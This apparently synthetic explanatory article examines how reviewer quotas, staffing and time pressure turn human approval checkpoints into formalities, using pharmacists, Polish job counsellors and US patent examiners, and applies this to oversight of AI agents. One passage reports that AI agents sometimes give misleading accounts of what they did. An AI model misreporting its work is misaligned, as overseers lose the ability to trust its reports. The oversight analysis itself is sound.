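# Reviewer quotas, staffing ratios and authority to refuse under production pressure

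## What an approval checkpoint is and how it becomes a formality

An approval checkpoint is a step at which a person must approve or reject an item before it takes effect. Pharmacists check prescriptions before patients get the drugs, underwriters approve mortgages before banks lend the money, and inspectors pass aircraft parts before the aircraft fly. Organizations now use the same kind of checkpoint for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps on their own. For example, a person must agree before an agent deletes files or pays an invoice.

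The reviewer, who decides at a checkpoint, normally works for the organization that wants the items approved. When managers set output targets, leave posts empty or promise a delivery date, the reviewer has something to lose by refusing an item. Production pressure is any demand for output, speed or delivery that has this effect. Under enough of it, reviewers can keep signing off items they have stopped reviewing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI could lead to catastrophe, describes such approval as "largely formal" and attributes it to reviewers who lack good evidence or the time to weigh it, or who have no authority to step in and no way to alter the result. Courts and regulators make a similar distinction when they ask whether a decision had meaningful human involvement or counts as solely automated.

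### The parts of a checkpoint

Marta, an invented hospital pharmacist, checks the prescriptions doctors write. She is the reviewer, and each prescription is an item. The proposed outcome is that the ward receives the drug at the dose on the form. The default outcome is what happens to an item if the reviewer finds no reason to act. The last part is the power to change what happens, which for Marta means holding the drug or getting the doctor to correct the dose.

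According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major platforms for building AI agents have converged on agents that pause before a consequential action, show a person the relevant information and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of an outside tool. The edit option matters because a reviewer who can only approve or reject has to throw out a whole item for one flaw, and will be more reluctant to reject it.

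At some checkpoints, an item goes ahead unless the reviewer steps in, so a reviewer who is ill or swamped approves everything by doing nothing. At others, the item waits for approval. Marta's drugs stay in the cabinet until she signs, and Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Waiting is safer, but a long queue puts pressure on the reviewer to approve. The ward phones Marta about unsigned prescriptions, so she gets used to signing whenever nothing has caught her eye. With coding agents, this habit is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

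### False approval and false refusal

Marta can let through a dose she should have stopped (a false approval) or stop one that was fine (a false refusal). *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), an economic analysis of how organizations choose projects, treats the two errors as a trade-off. If a committee of fixed size requires wider agreement to accept a project, it accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

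Suppose two pharmacists check every prescription independently, and each wrongly passes 20% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 20% of the good ones. If one signature is enough, 36% of the bad prescriptions get through (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of the good ones are stopped (0.2 × 0.2). If the hospital requires both signatures, 4% of the bad ones get through and 36% of the good ones are stopped.

Anthropic faced the same trade-off when it built an automated approver to review its coding agent's actions in place of the user. A quick filter, tuned to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of dangerous ones. The company then added a slower stage that rechecked whatever the filter had stopped. The share of ordinary actions blocked fell to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose to 17%.

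A stricter reviewer approves fewer bad items but rejects more good ones. To reduce both errors, the reviewer has to get better at telling good items from bad. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, observes that a person can usually extract only part of the relevant information, and emphasizes the time and effort that go into deciding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring using signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people pick out a signal from noise. In this account, the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in.

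Production pressure harms review in two ways. Reviewers with less time notice fewer cues and make more errors, both false approvals and false refusals. When reviewers are penalised for refusing, they want more evidence before they refuse, so a larger share of their errors are false approvals.

A reviewer's bias toward approval is hard to see from outside. If ten prescriptions in a thousand are dangerous, a pharmacist who signs all thousand makes the right decision 99% of the time and never delays a ward, but her catch rate, the share of defective items that she rejects, is zero.

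### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and fitting intentions (roughly, wanting to do the job properly). An employer cannot give a reviewer self-control or good intentions, but it can supply much of what these conditions depend on: time, knowledge of the case and of the system, authority, and protection from punishment for refusing. Marta starts with all four of these supports, and the hospital removes them one at a time.

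Suppose a hospital pharmacist has to approve 400 prescriptions in an eight-hour shift. She has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks, but checking a dose against a patient's kidney function takes her three minutes. So she only makes sure that the name and the drug match before she signs. The hospital's records look the same as they did when she had time to check the doses.

Marta's approval would also be a formality if she had enough time but no chart. In this case, a dosing program fills in the prescriptions, and her screen shows the drug, the dose and a green tick. She can't see the patient's weight or blood results, and nobody has told her that the program does badly with children. Looking at that screen for ten minutes wouldn't help her judge whether the dose is safe. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer's knowledge need not be perfect, but it has to be enough to recognize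 a risk and know what would reduce it.

Authority to refuse is the power to stop or change an outcome without permission from those who want it approved. In the third version, Marta has the time and the chart, spots an overdose and presses "hold". The hold goes to a ward manager who needs the bed, and the manager releases the drug. Marta's name stays on the record as the pharmacist who checked it. Sterz and colleagues call choices like hers "pseudo-options". Their examples include stop buttons that don't work and workplaces where others ignore the person's action by default.

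In the last version, the button works, but the hospital ranks its pharmacists by prescriptions cleared, and the colleague who put the most prescriptions on hold lost her shifts in the spring. Marta sees a dose that is probably too high, but she signs because she is worried about her rent. An audit of her formal powers would find nothing wrong, because she can refuse, even though refusing is unattractive. The deterrent can be much milder than a lost job. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they could justify overriding it.

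That last need is the easiest to leave out of a description of oversight because it concerns the personnel office more than the checkpoint, but it does appear in the recent literature on AI. Gaube and colleagues count the economic cost and reputational harm of intervening among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible, and they warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of a system's output. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) would remove such targets altogether and keep oversight away from anyone who benefits from the approval.

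### A real case: the Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for, and the third profile, assigned to about a third of the unemployed, excluded them from most programmes. The counsellor served as a checkpoint and could change the result. Jędrzej Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* (HIIG, 2018) that the tool's designers meant it as advice and left the decision to the counsellor, but many counsellors treated the computer's answer as final. According to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors altered the profile in 0.58% of cases.

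The working conditions set by the ministry explain much of that number. In 2014, each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people. By December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Counsellors could accept the computed profile without explanation. They also had the authority to change it, but they had to type out a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a green warning that it registered all changes.

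The counsellors still used some judgment, however. Almost half of them (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, and some of their decisions had moved to an earlier step that no log recorded. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors had a lot of discretion when they turned a person's answers into ticks on a fixed list. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, for example, and one counsellor entered it as "too much competition" or as a lack of job-search skills, depending on what she took the real problem to be.

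### Careless reviewers and badly arranged jobs

People are much more tempted to blame laziness when one pharmacist misses an overdose than when they try to explain the Polish figure. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, calls this the person approach: it traces errors to forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation in whoever made them. Reason, a psychologist, preferred the system approach, which looks for the conditions that made the error likely, such as time pressure and understaffing. These conditions follow from decisions by designers and managers, which can go years without causing visible harm until they coincide with somebody's slip. His main argument is that mishaps fall into patterns, with the same circumstances provoking similar errors whoever is involved. He also cites work on aircraft maintenance that judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless.

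NHS England's *Being fair tool* turns this idea into a procedure. It is for use when an inquiry into a patient safety incident raises concerns about one member of staff. Its first step is a "substitution test", in which the inquiry considers whether equally trained and experienced peers, facing the same situation, would probably have done what this person did. If so, the inquiry stays focused on the system, unless there are continuing concerns about recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. Any competent pharmacist given Marta's 72 seconds per prescription would miss some overdoses, so replacing her would achieve nothing. But if colleagues under the same load catch an overdose that she missed, the inquiry would look at her training and supervision before looking at her.

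The test is less reliable when a whole team has fallen into signing things unread, because any substitute from that team would do the same, and the test would clear people who could have done better. Even then, the habit may have a cause outside the team. As Sterz and colleagues note, it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when an automated system is reliable, and a long stretch without bad consequences can teach people to be careless. So a reviewer's carelessness can't always be separated from a badly arranged job. But an employer that has withheld one of the four things a reviewer needs is poorly placed to blame the reviewer first.

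In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed "human error" by operators whose control room had given them wrong information about the cooling water. Elish means more than a scapegoat, because blaming the operator also protects the belief that the technology was sound.

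*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes people in a moral crumple zone as wanting to avoid punishment but having no room for discretion. A reviewer whose approval has become a formality fits this description well. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation.

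### Why the evidence comes from older fields

Research on people who approve the work of AI agents is young, and much of its argument draws on studies of earlier kinds of automation. Pharmacies, hospitals, aircraft factories, lenders and claims offices have run approval roles under pressure for decades. Researchers can compare these cases because workloads and pay schemes have changed over that time, and regulators and courts have investigated failures. Reason similarly urged hospital managers to learn from aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control, while granting that these might seem remote from clinical practice.

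Applying these results to AI is an inference, and some parts of it are safer than others. A pharmacist has the same seventy-two seconds whether a doctor or a program wrote the prescription, and the fear of losing one's job depends little on what is being reviewed. It is less safe to assume that reviewers will catch a program's errors as well as a doctor's. Gaube and colleagues point to systems that are opaque, act on their own across several steps and change in performance over time. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them and sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. They also cite studies in which users took fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. An experienced pharmacist has some idea what a tired doctor's mistake looks like but may not know what a program's looks like. A company that puts people in charge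 of coding agents therefore can't copy a safe workload from a pharmacy and would have to measure what its own reviewers catch.

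## Time per decision and what patent examiners do when it is cut

When the hospital gave Marta 400 prescriptions for an eight-hour shift, it also gave her 72 seconds for each one, whether or not any manager had done the division. Every throughput target is a time budget of this kind. An organization can also work in the other direction, from the time a proper check takes to the number of people it has to employ:

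reviewers needed = (items × mean minutes per item) ÷ (working minutes per reviewer × planned load)

Planned load is the share of a reviewer's working time that the organization expects to fill with items.

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,200 decisions on benefit claims a day. Each takes 12 minutes to check, and a reviewer has 360 minutes a day for checking. The checks take 14,400 minutes in total, so the office needs 40 reviewers if they are busy for all of that time and 48 if it plans for them to be busy for 85% of it.

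Those 12 minutes are enough only when the reviewer agrees with the draft. To refuse it, she has to identify the error, find the evidence and write her reasons, which might take 40 minutes in all. If she refuses one draft in ten, the mean rises to 14.8 minutes (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 40), and the office needs 59 reviewers at 85% load.

If the office employs only ten reviewers, they have an average of three minutes per draft. Refusing one draft in ten, or 120 a day, would take 4,800 minutes at 40 minutes each, but the ten reviewers have only 3,600 minutes a day between them. Even if they approved every other draft unread, they could refuse at most 90 a day, or 7.5%. The number of reviewers therefore limits the override rate (the share of items on which reviewers reject or change the proposal), however bad the drafts are.

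### Why queues grow near full load

The office needs the spare 15% because work doesn't arrive evenly. Forty reviewers can check exactly 1,200 drafts a day. If 1,140 drafts come in one day, they have 720 minutes to spare, but they can't save those minutes for the next day, when 1,260 drafts come in and 60 remain at closing time. The backlog therefore tends to grow even though the office has enough staff for an average day. Forty-eight reviewers could check 1,440 drafts a day and would clear the leftovers the next morning.

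In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one reviewer checks items that arrive at random and take randomly varying times to check. The average wait before a check begins is the mean checking time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). For checks that average 12 minutes, the wait is 68 minutes at 85% load, nearly four hours at 95% and about 20 hours at 99%. A large team with a shared queue has much shorter waits, but these also climb steeply as the load nears 100%.

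An office with a growing queue can hire people, let claimants wait or spend less time on each draft. Reviewers usually control only the last of these.

### How the patent office sets examiners' hours

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) cuts its examiners' time by rule, which makes it a good place to study how reviewers work with less time. A patent examiner reads an application, searches for prior art (earlier patents and publications that could show the invention to be old or obvious) and either grants the patent or writes out the grounds for rejecting the application. This work takes an average of 19 hours per application, including replies to the applicant's arguments. US law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

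The office allots hours according to the technology and the examiner's grade on the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts the hours for the same application by roughly 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, give the hours for one of the most complex fields and one of the least complex. The cuts are proportionally the same in both:

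| Pay grade | Artificial intelligence (hours) | Compound tools (hours) | Share of GS-7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | 100% |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 88% |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 78% |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 70% |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 61% |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | 56% |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 52% |

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. They matched these to the promotion records of about 9,000 examiners and followed each examiner from grade to grade. The same examiner's grant rate rose with every promotion. It was 19 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, and the office granted 68% of applications overall. With further controls, including one for years of service, the rise was smaller but still at least 9 points.

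Examiners also seem to have searched less. The share of a patent's prior-art citations that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman call this share a crude proxy for effort. The share of rejections based on obviousness fell by about as much. Obviousness is the ground for rejection that takes the most work. An examiner can show that an invention isn't new with one earlier document that covers it, but to show that it is obvious, she usually has to piece several documents together and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

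The extra patents were probably weaker. Owners must pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, and patents granted at GS-14 were 42 points less likely to be renewed at eight years than those granted at GS-7. However, renewal is better evidence of commercial value than of legal validity, since a valid patent can be commercially worthless.

These estimates imply that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), a brief on reforms that Frakes and Wasserman proposed, gives a figure of about 40,000.

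### Ruling out experience and looser supervision

A promotion changes an examiner's time per decision, but it also comes with more experience and higher pay, and near the top grades she works with less supervision. Lenient examiners might also be more likely to win promotions or stay in the job. Comparing each examiner with her own earlier record addresses that last possibility, because an examiner who was always lenient would show no change.

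Examiners spend different lengths of time in a grade, so Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of promotion from that of years of service. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually declined within the grade. Among examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more, grant rates were about 7 percentage points lower than when they entered the grade. Experience by itself seems to have made them stricter. Higher pay is unlikely to explain the jumps at promotion, because raises within a grade brought no matching rise in grants.

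Supervision is harder to rule out. Up to GS-13, a senior examiner must approve an examiner's decisions. Partial signing authority lets the examiner issue a first decision alone, and at GS-14 she can sign everything herself. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where formal supervision stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may relax informally as an examiner rises, and that she may then put in less effort. But an examiner putting in less effort would probably make fewer rejections of every kind. Obviousness rejections fell the most, and rejections for lack of usefulness or patentable subject matter, which need no prior-art search, didn't fall at all. Supervisors would also have had to relax at each promotion and then slowly tighten again to produce the pattern within grades.

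### A second opinion from Europe

Senior examiners may grant more patents without making more errors, since junior examiners with plenty of time might reject too many good applications. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, tested this on drug patents by checking whether the European Patent Office had granted the matching application. The European office applies similar standards but spends more on each application and uses teams of examiners.

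They separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as its dosage or the way a patient takes it. Active ingredients are easier to check because examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures and clearer rules for judging them. In the year after a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that Europe also approved was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the year before. For active-ingredient patents, the drop was 2.3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. This difference is consistent with time being the cause, since a cut in hours should do the most harm where the work takes longest.

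The best evidence on this point comes from February 2010, when the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, whatever their grade. European approval of secondary patents then rose, while approval of active-ingredient patents showed no effect. Because the extra time didn't depend on promotion, changes in rank, pay or supervision can't easily explain this.

Frakes and Wasserman also estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for secondary drug patents would save more in later litigation alone than the extra hours would cost. One year of such reviews would also bring cheaper generic drugs to market earlier, by a combined 16.9 years across all the drugs affected, although lower expected profits might discourage companies from developing some new drugs.

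However, *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) points to rejections that examiners had cut and pasted, and concludes that the office can't count on extra hours alone to make their work more thorough.

### Why less time means more approvals

Reviewers who see less of the evidence could err in either direction, but patent examiners err toward granting because a rejection requires a search and a written argument, while a grant requires no reasons. If the hours run out before the search turns up anything usable, the examiner has to grant.

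The way the office measures output adds to the pressure. According to the USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), each application is worth two "counts" of production credit, the last part of which is for closing the case by a grant, an abandonment or an appeal. A hard application that needs a long written argument therefore earns no more counts than an easy one.

Poland's job counsellors were in much the same position, since they had to type out a justification for changing a profile but not for accepting it. Judges who hear disability claims in the United States are also in this position, because granting a claim is quicker than denying it. Paying reviewers for volume gives them even more reason to choose the quicker option.

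If an item failed unless the reviewer wrote reasons to approve it, a shortage of time would produce more refusals or a longer queue. An organization can therefore predict which error its reviewers will make under pressure by identifying which decision takes less effort. It can reduce the bias by crediting a refusal with the extra time it takes, as in the 59-reviewer calculation.

### Whether skilled reviewers are simply faster

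Frakes and Wasserman accept that experienced examiners need less time, and they call some reduction on promotion prudent. But an examiner's grant rate jumps when she is promoted, whereas it would stay level if the cut in time only matched her gain in speed.

Examiners adapt to some extent. In the drug study, European approval of their secondary patents fell after a promotion, stayed low for several quarters and then rose slowly. This suggests that a skilled reviewer can learn to work with less time, but she lets through more bad items while she is learning, and the next promotion cuts her hours again. The office seems to cut the hours too much, because it assumes that a GS-14 examiner can do the same work in about half the time.

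### Examination time since 2025

In October 2025, the USPTO raised the share of the production target that an examiner must reach for a "fully successful" rating from 95% to 100%. For someone who had been working at the old minimum, this means 5% less time per application. Production also now counts for 40% of the rating, up from 30%. The factors the USPTO uses to set the targets still give a GS-14 examiner about half the hours per application that a GS-7 gets.

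The office raised the weights of quality and production by the same amount. Supervisors must now carry out at least four in-depth reviews of each examiner's work per quarter, instead of two, and briefly check every first decision by senior examiners before it goes out. It is doubtful how well these reviews can protect quality. In May 2025, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that supervisors' quality reviews probably gave too favourable a picture. GAO also held focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, who overwhelmingly said that their evaluations depended more on production counts than on thorough searches (IPWatchdog, *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts*, 2025). When the new targets came in, some examiners said they expected patent quality to slip (Robertson, *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow*, 2025).

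The USPTO has a reason to hurry. About 838,000 applications were waiting for a first decision in January 2025, and the office estimates that cutting the wait by one week adds about $35,000 to a US company's value on average. It has expanded its AI search tools and is looking to AI agents for more help. Acting Commissioner for Patents Barry Schindler suggests that agents could shorten the review process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

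According to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026), the backlog had fallen to about 756,000 applications by August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision was 11% longer than in January 2025. Examiner attrition rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. The examiners' union and former officials, among others, told GAO that the heavier workload could keep attrition high. Unless attrition falls, GAO considers the office unlikely to reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 waiting applications before 2031, even with each examiner doing more.

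## Quotas and workload caps, from pharmacists to cytology laboratories

A quota is a minimum output, set as a fixed number or a formula, that an individual reviewer has to meet. A target is a level of output that managers aim for, and it becomes a quota once they hold an individual to it. The production target that the USPTO sets for each examiner is a quota. California has banned quotas for pharmacists at large chains, and Ohio has banned some pharmacist quotas. Federal rules set a workload cap for people who screen Pap smears for signs of cancer, which limits how many slides one person may examine in a day.

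### What a pharmacist checks at the counter

Suppose Marta leaves the hospital for a chain pharmacy. Technicians type in the prescriptions and count the tablets, but she must verify each order before it leaves the counter. She makes sure that the prescription is genuine and complete, compares the drug and dose with the patient's age, allergies and other medicines, and then checks the label and tablets against the prescription. If the drug is an opioid or another controlled substance, she also shares responsibility with the doctor under federal law for ensuring that the prescription has a legitimate medical purpose. Warning signs include very high doses, early refills and certain combinations of drugs.

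When Marta has a doubt about a prescription, she usually has to phone the doctor. At 20 prescriptions an hour, a ten-minute call takes up the time for three others. If the store promises customers a 15-minute wait, several people behind that patient may get their medicine late.

In *Beyond Prescription Volume*, Mostafavi (2026) describes this conflict from experience managing a busy chain pharmacy. The number of prescriptions sold could determine the store's tier, which affected the manager's chance of a bonus. Pausing to answer a patient's question could worsen the store's record on promised waiting times. In one case, Mostafavi called a prescriber about a patient who was taking clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, with the stomach drug omeprazole, and got the omeprazole changed. That call added almost nothing to the count of prescriptions verified per hour.

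Vaccination targets have a similar flaw. A pharmacist who reviews a patient's history may rightly conclude that the patient should wait or doesn't need the vaccine, but a count of doses given gives no credit for that work. Mostafavi's article is one person's account and can't show how often such metrics change a decision, but it does show which decisions they make harder.

### Evidence of strain and evidence of errors

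Surveys of pharmacists mostly measure strain. *Pharmacist Burnout Poses Challenges to Patient Access* (Coustasse, 2026) draws on several datasets that show high rates of burnout, especially emotional exhaustion, and link it to plans to leave the job. In a Missouri Board of Pharmacy survey that the New York Times reported in 2020, about 60% of nearly 1,000 pharmacists said they felt pressured or intimidated to meet metrics that might interfere with safe care. This finding is more relevant to pharmacists' safety checks, but the survey measured reported pressure rather than mistakes, and unhappy pharmacists may have been more likely to answer.

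For their *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies* (2003), Flynn, Barker and Carnahan had observers inspect 4,481 filled prescriptions. They found 77 errors, or 1.7%, and judged five of them clinically important. This gives a base rate for errors but doesn't show how much of it is due to workload.

Malone and colleagues (2007) studied 672 US pharmacies and found that each additional prescription per pharmacist hour was associated with a 3% higher risk of dispensing two drugs that can interact dangerously. If that relationship held over a wide range, a pharmacist handling ten more prescriptions an hour would have about a third more risk (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). But the study compared pharmacies rather than changing the workload at any of them, and busy pharmacies may also differ from quiet ones in their patients, software and staff.

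There is some evidence that heavier workloads cause harm, but it is weaker than the evidence on patent examiners, whom Frakes and Wasserman could follow through repeated cuts in their examination time. The evidence about quotas themselves is weaker still. A pharmacy can be dangerously busy without a quota, and one with enough staff might have a quota that does little damage.

### How California defines a quota

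California's *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7*, in force since 2022, bars pharmacy chains from setting quotas or telling their staff about them. It defines a quota as "a fixed number or formula" that relates to duties requiring a pharmacist's or technician's licence and that the chain uses to measure or evaluate how many times an individual performs tasks or provides services while on duty. The definition names quotas for prescriptions filled, services rendered, programs offered and revenue obtained.

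The section permits three kinds of measurement. A chain can track a store's revenue if it doesn't calculate the figure from the work of individual pharmacists. It can also evaluate a pharmacist's competence, performance or quality of care, and use metrics that regulators require, as long as neither involves a quota.

Quarles' *New Limitations on Chain Pharmacy Quotas in California*, a law firm's note on the statute, explains that the ban covers only chains with at least 75 stores in the state. The state's pharmacy board can take action against a pharmacy that breaks the ban, unless the pharmacy shows by clear and convincing evidence that the quota violated its own policy. That defence could help a chain whose written policy forbids quotas but whose district managers still use them.

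Some of the numbers that managers actually use are hard to classify under this definition.

Quarles considers it arguably lawful for a chain to set a store-level target, such as 2,000 prescriptions a week for each store, because the statute seems to cover only measures of individuals. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Outpatient Pharmacy Minimum Standards* (2024) gives a similar example under Ohio's nearly identical definition. A pharmacy with two pharmacists may aim for 20 vaccinations a week and offer incentives for reaching that goal, but it may not require ten from each pharmacist or penalize either for giving fewer.

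This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. If a store has only one pharmacist, the store's figures are also hers. A pharmacist who counts on a monthly bonus will feel its loss much as she would feel a fine.

A sign that promises prescriptions in 15 minutes sets a fixed number, but that number limits how long customers wait and doesn't count how often anyone performs a task. On its own, the promise probably falls outside the definition of a quota. The case for calling it a quota is much stronger if the chain also requires each pharmacist to have 95% of her prescriptions ready on time, because the chain is then using a formula to judge her individual output. Either way, the promise can put pressure on her because customers expect their prescriptions within 15 minutes.

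Marta's old hospital ranked its pharmacists by prescriptions cleared. A chain that did the same could argue that it had fixed no number, because a pharmacist's rank depends on how many prescriptions her colleagues clear. If the chain disciplined everyone in the bottom tenth, the board could answer that "the bottom tenth" is a formula. The wording leaves room for both arguments. A ranking may even be harder on pharmacists than a quota, because someone is always last however fast the group works, while pharmacists who meet a quota can then slow down.

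### Ohio and other states

The Ohio Administrative Code's *Outpatient Pharmacies* bans quotas only for ancillary services such as vaccinations and refill reminders, not for dispensing, the step where pharmacists check prescriptions. The ban does apply to any outpatient pharmacy open to the public, however small its owner.

Ohio relies on general duties for dispensing. A pharmacy must schedule enough staff to minimize fatigue and distraction, and it may not base staffing on prescription volume alone. It must also give pharmacists "sufficient time" to review prescriptions, counsel patients and do their other work. The rules set no numbers for staffing or time, so an inspector has to judge each pharmacy's circumstances, and the owner can dispute that judgment.

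Other Ohio rules are easier to check. Staff who work more than six hours in a row can take an uninterrupted 30-minute break, and an employer can't require anyone to work more than 13 hours in a day. If pharmacists ask for more staff, the company can't punish them for asking, and it must reply in writing within 14 business days and keep a copy for inspectors. It must also either adopt a policy that lets the pharmacist on duty limit vaccinations and other extra services when they become unsafe, or not overrule her when she limits them. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy says the policy must include concrete steps for staff to take during a shortage.

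Ohio also normally requires pharmacists to dispense a new prescription within three business days, and each late one is a separate violation by the pharmacy. This deadline could push pharmacists to approve doubtful prescriptions, but a prescription doesn't count as late if the pharmacist needs the prescriber to clarify it, considers its origin suspicious or judges that she can't dispense it safely. A company that sets turnaround times for other reviewers could copy this exception, so that raising a doubt never makes an item overdue.

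By 2019, Oregon could discipline a pharmacy for production quotas, but only to the extent that they interfered with proper professional service. This test covers rankings and waiting times as well as fixed numbers, but the regulator has to show interference. Tennessee barred pharmacists from dispensing at an hourly or daily rate that endangered the public, but did not specify the rate. West Virginia required a technician to help the pharmacist if a pharmacy averaged more than 15 prescriptions an hour over a day. The American Pharmacists Association's *Pharmacy Well-being & Workplace Policy Explorer and Comparison Tool* now sorts state policies under more than a dozen questions, including whether a state limits how many prescriptions staff can fill in a given time and whether staff have a right to refuse unsafe working conditions.

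Ohio had already shown that a regulator could act on a vague standard. Safety violations at CVS stores led to more than $1.5 million in fines before the new rules took effect in May 2024, according to the trade outlet Supermarket News. Until then, the state's staffing rule required little more than appropriate staff to operate a pharmacy safely and effectively.

Regulators also have to decide whom to punish. When California passed its ban, the bill stated that the pharmacy board couldn't penalize companies for workplaces that "leave little choice but noncompliance". The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) has since developed a decision tree to help its members determine whether the owner, the supervising pharmacist or both should be held responsible for a violation. NABP's *Report of the Committee on Law Enforcement/Legislation* (2026) describes its approach as looking for systemic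 causes rather than just disciplining individuals, much like the NHS tool for judging staff after a patient safety incident.

### The Walgreens and CVS cases

The US Justice Department has accused the two largest pharmacy chains of working their pharmacists so hard that they filled unlawful opioid prescriptions. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the accusation was true.

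The government alleged that Walgreens pharmacists filled millions of invalid prescriptions between August 2012 and March 2023 and ignored clear warning signs, including early refills and a commonly abused combination of three drugs. The government also alleged that Walgreens pressed its pharmacists to fill prescriptions quickly without confirming that they were legitimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement* (2025). In April 2025 the company agreed to pay $300 million, plus $50 million if it was sold or merged before 2032, Legal Newsline reported. Walgreens said it strongly disagreed with the government's legal theory and admitted no liability.

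The CVS complaint, which a court unsealed in December 2024, alleged that the company deliberately set staffing too low to dispense the drugs safely (Insurance Journal, *CVS Accused of Illegal Opioid Dispensing in Whistleblower Suit*, 2024). *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (Durkin Richer, 2026) reports the further allegation that low staffing, performance metrics and incentive pay together led pharmacists to rush through prescriptions without confirming that they were legitimate. The Justice Department also accused CVS of preventing pharmacists from warning one another about certain prescribers.

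CVS disputed the allegations and in April 2025 asked the judge to dismiss most of the claims, arguing that the government had not adequately alleged that the company willfully put profits over safety (Law360's *United States of America et al v. CVS Health Corporation et al* lists the filing). It had also complained that the authorities were holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice" for opioids. This complaint has some merit, because an unclear standard also makes pharmacists more likely to refuse genuine prescriptions, which leaves patients in pain. But pharmacists need more time per prescription when the standard is unclear, so the complaint is a weak defense of short staffing.

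In October 2026 CVS agreed to pay $315 million to settle a Justice Department case over opioid prescriptions, without admitting wrongdoing. According to Claims Journal's *CVS Settles Justice Department Case Over Opioid Prescriptions for $315 Million* (2026), CVS must also set up processes to monitor its pharmacies, receive reports of potentially illegal dispensing and evaluate doctors it suspects of illegal prescribing.

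In a separate case, the federal judge Charles Breyer held Walgreens liable in August 2022, after a trial without a jury, for its part in San Francisco's opioid epidemic. He found that the company had not given its pharmacists enough time, staff or resources to investigate suspicious prescriptions. Walgreens disagreed with the decision and later settled with the city for about $230 million. The finding concerns one chain in one city, but unlike the Justice Department's two settlements, it is based on evidence that both sides could challenge at trial.

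### A cap on slides

Even a perfectly enforced ban on quotas wouldn't give Marta more time, because the chain could still leave her alone with 400 prescriptions a day. A workload cap limits how much work one person can be given. The best-known example comes from cytology, the study of cells under a microscope.

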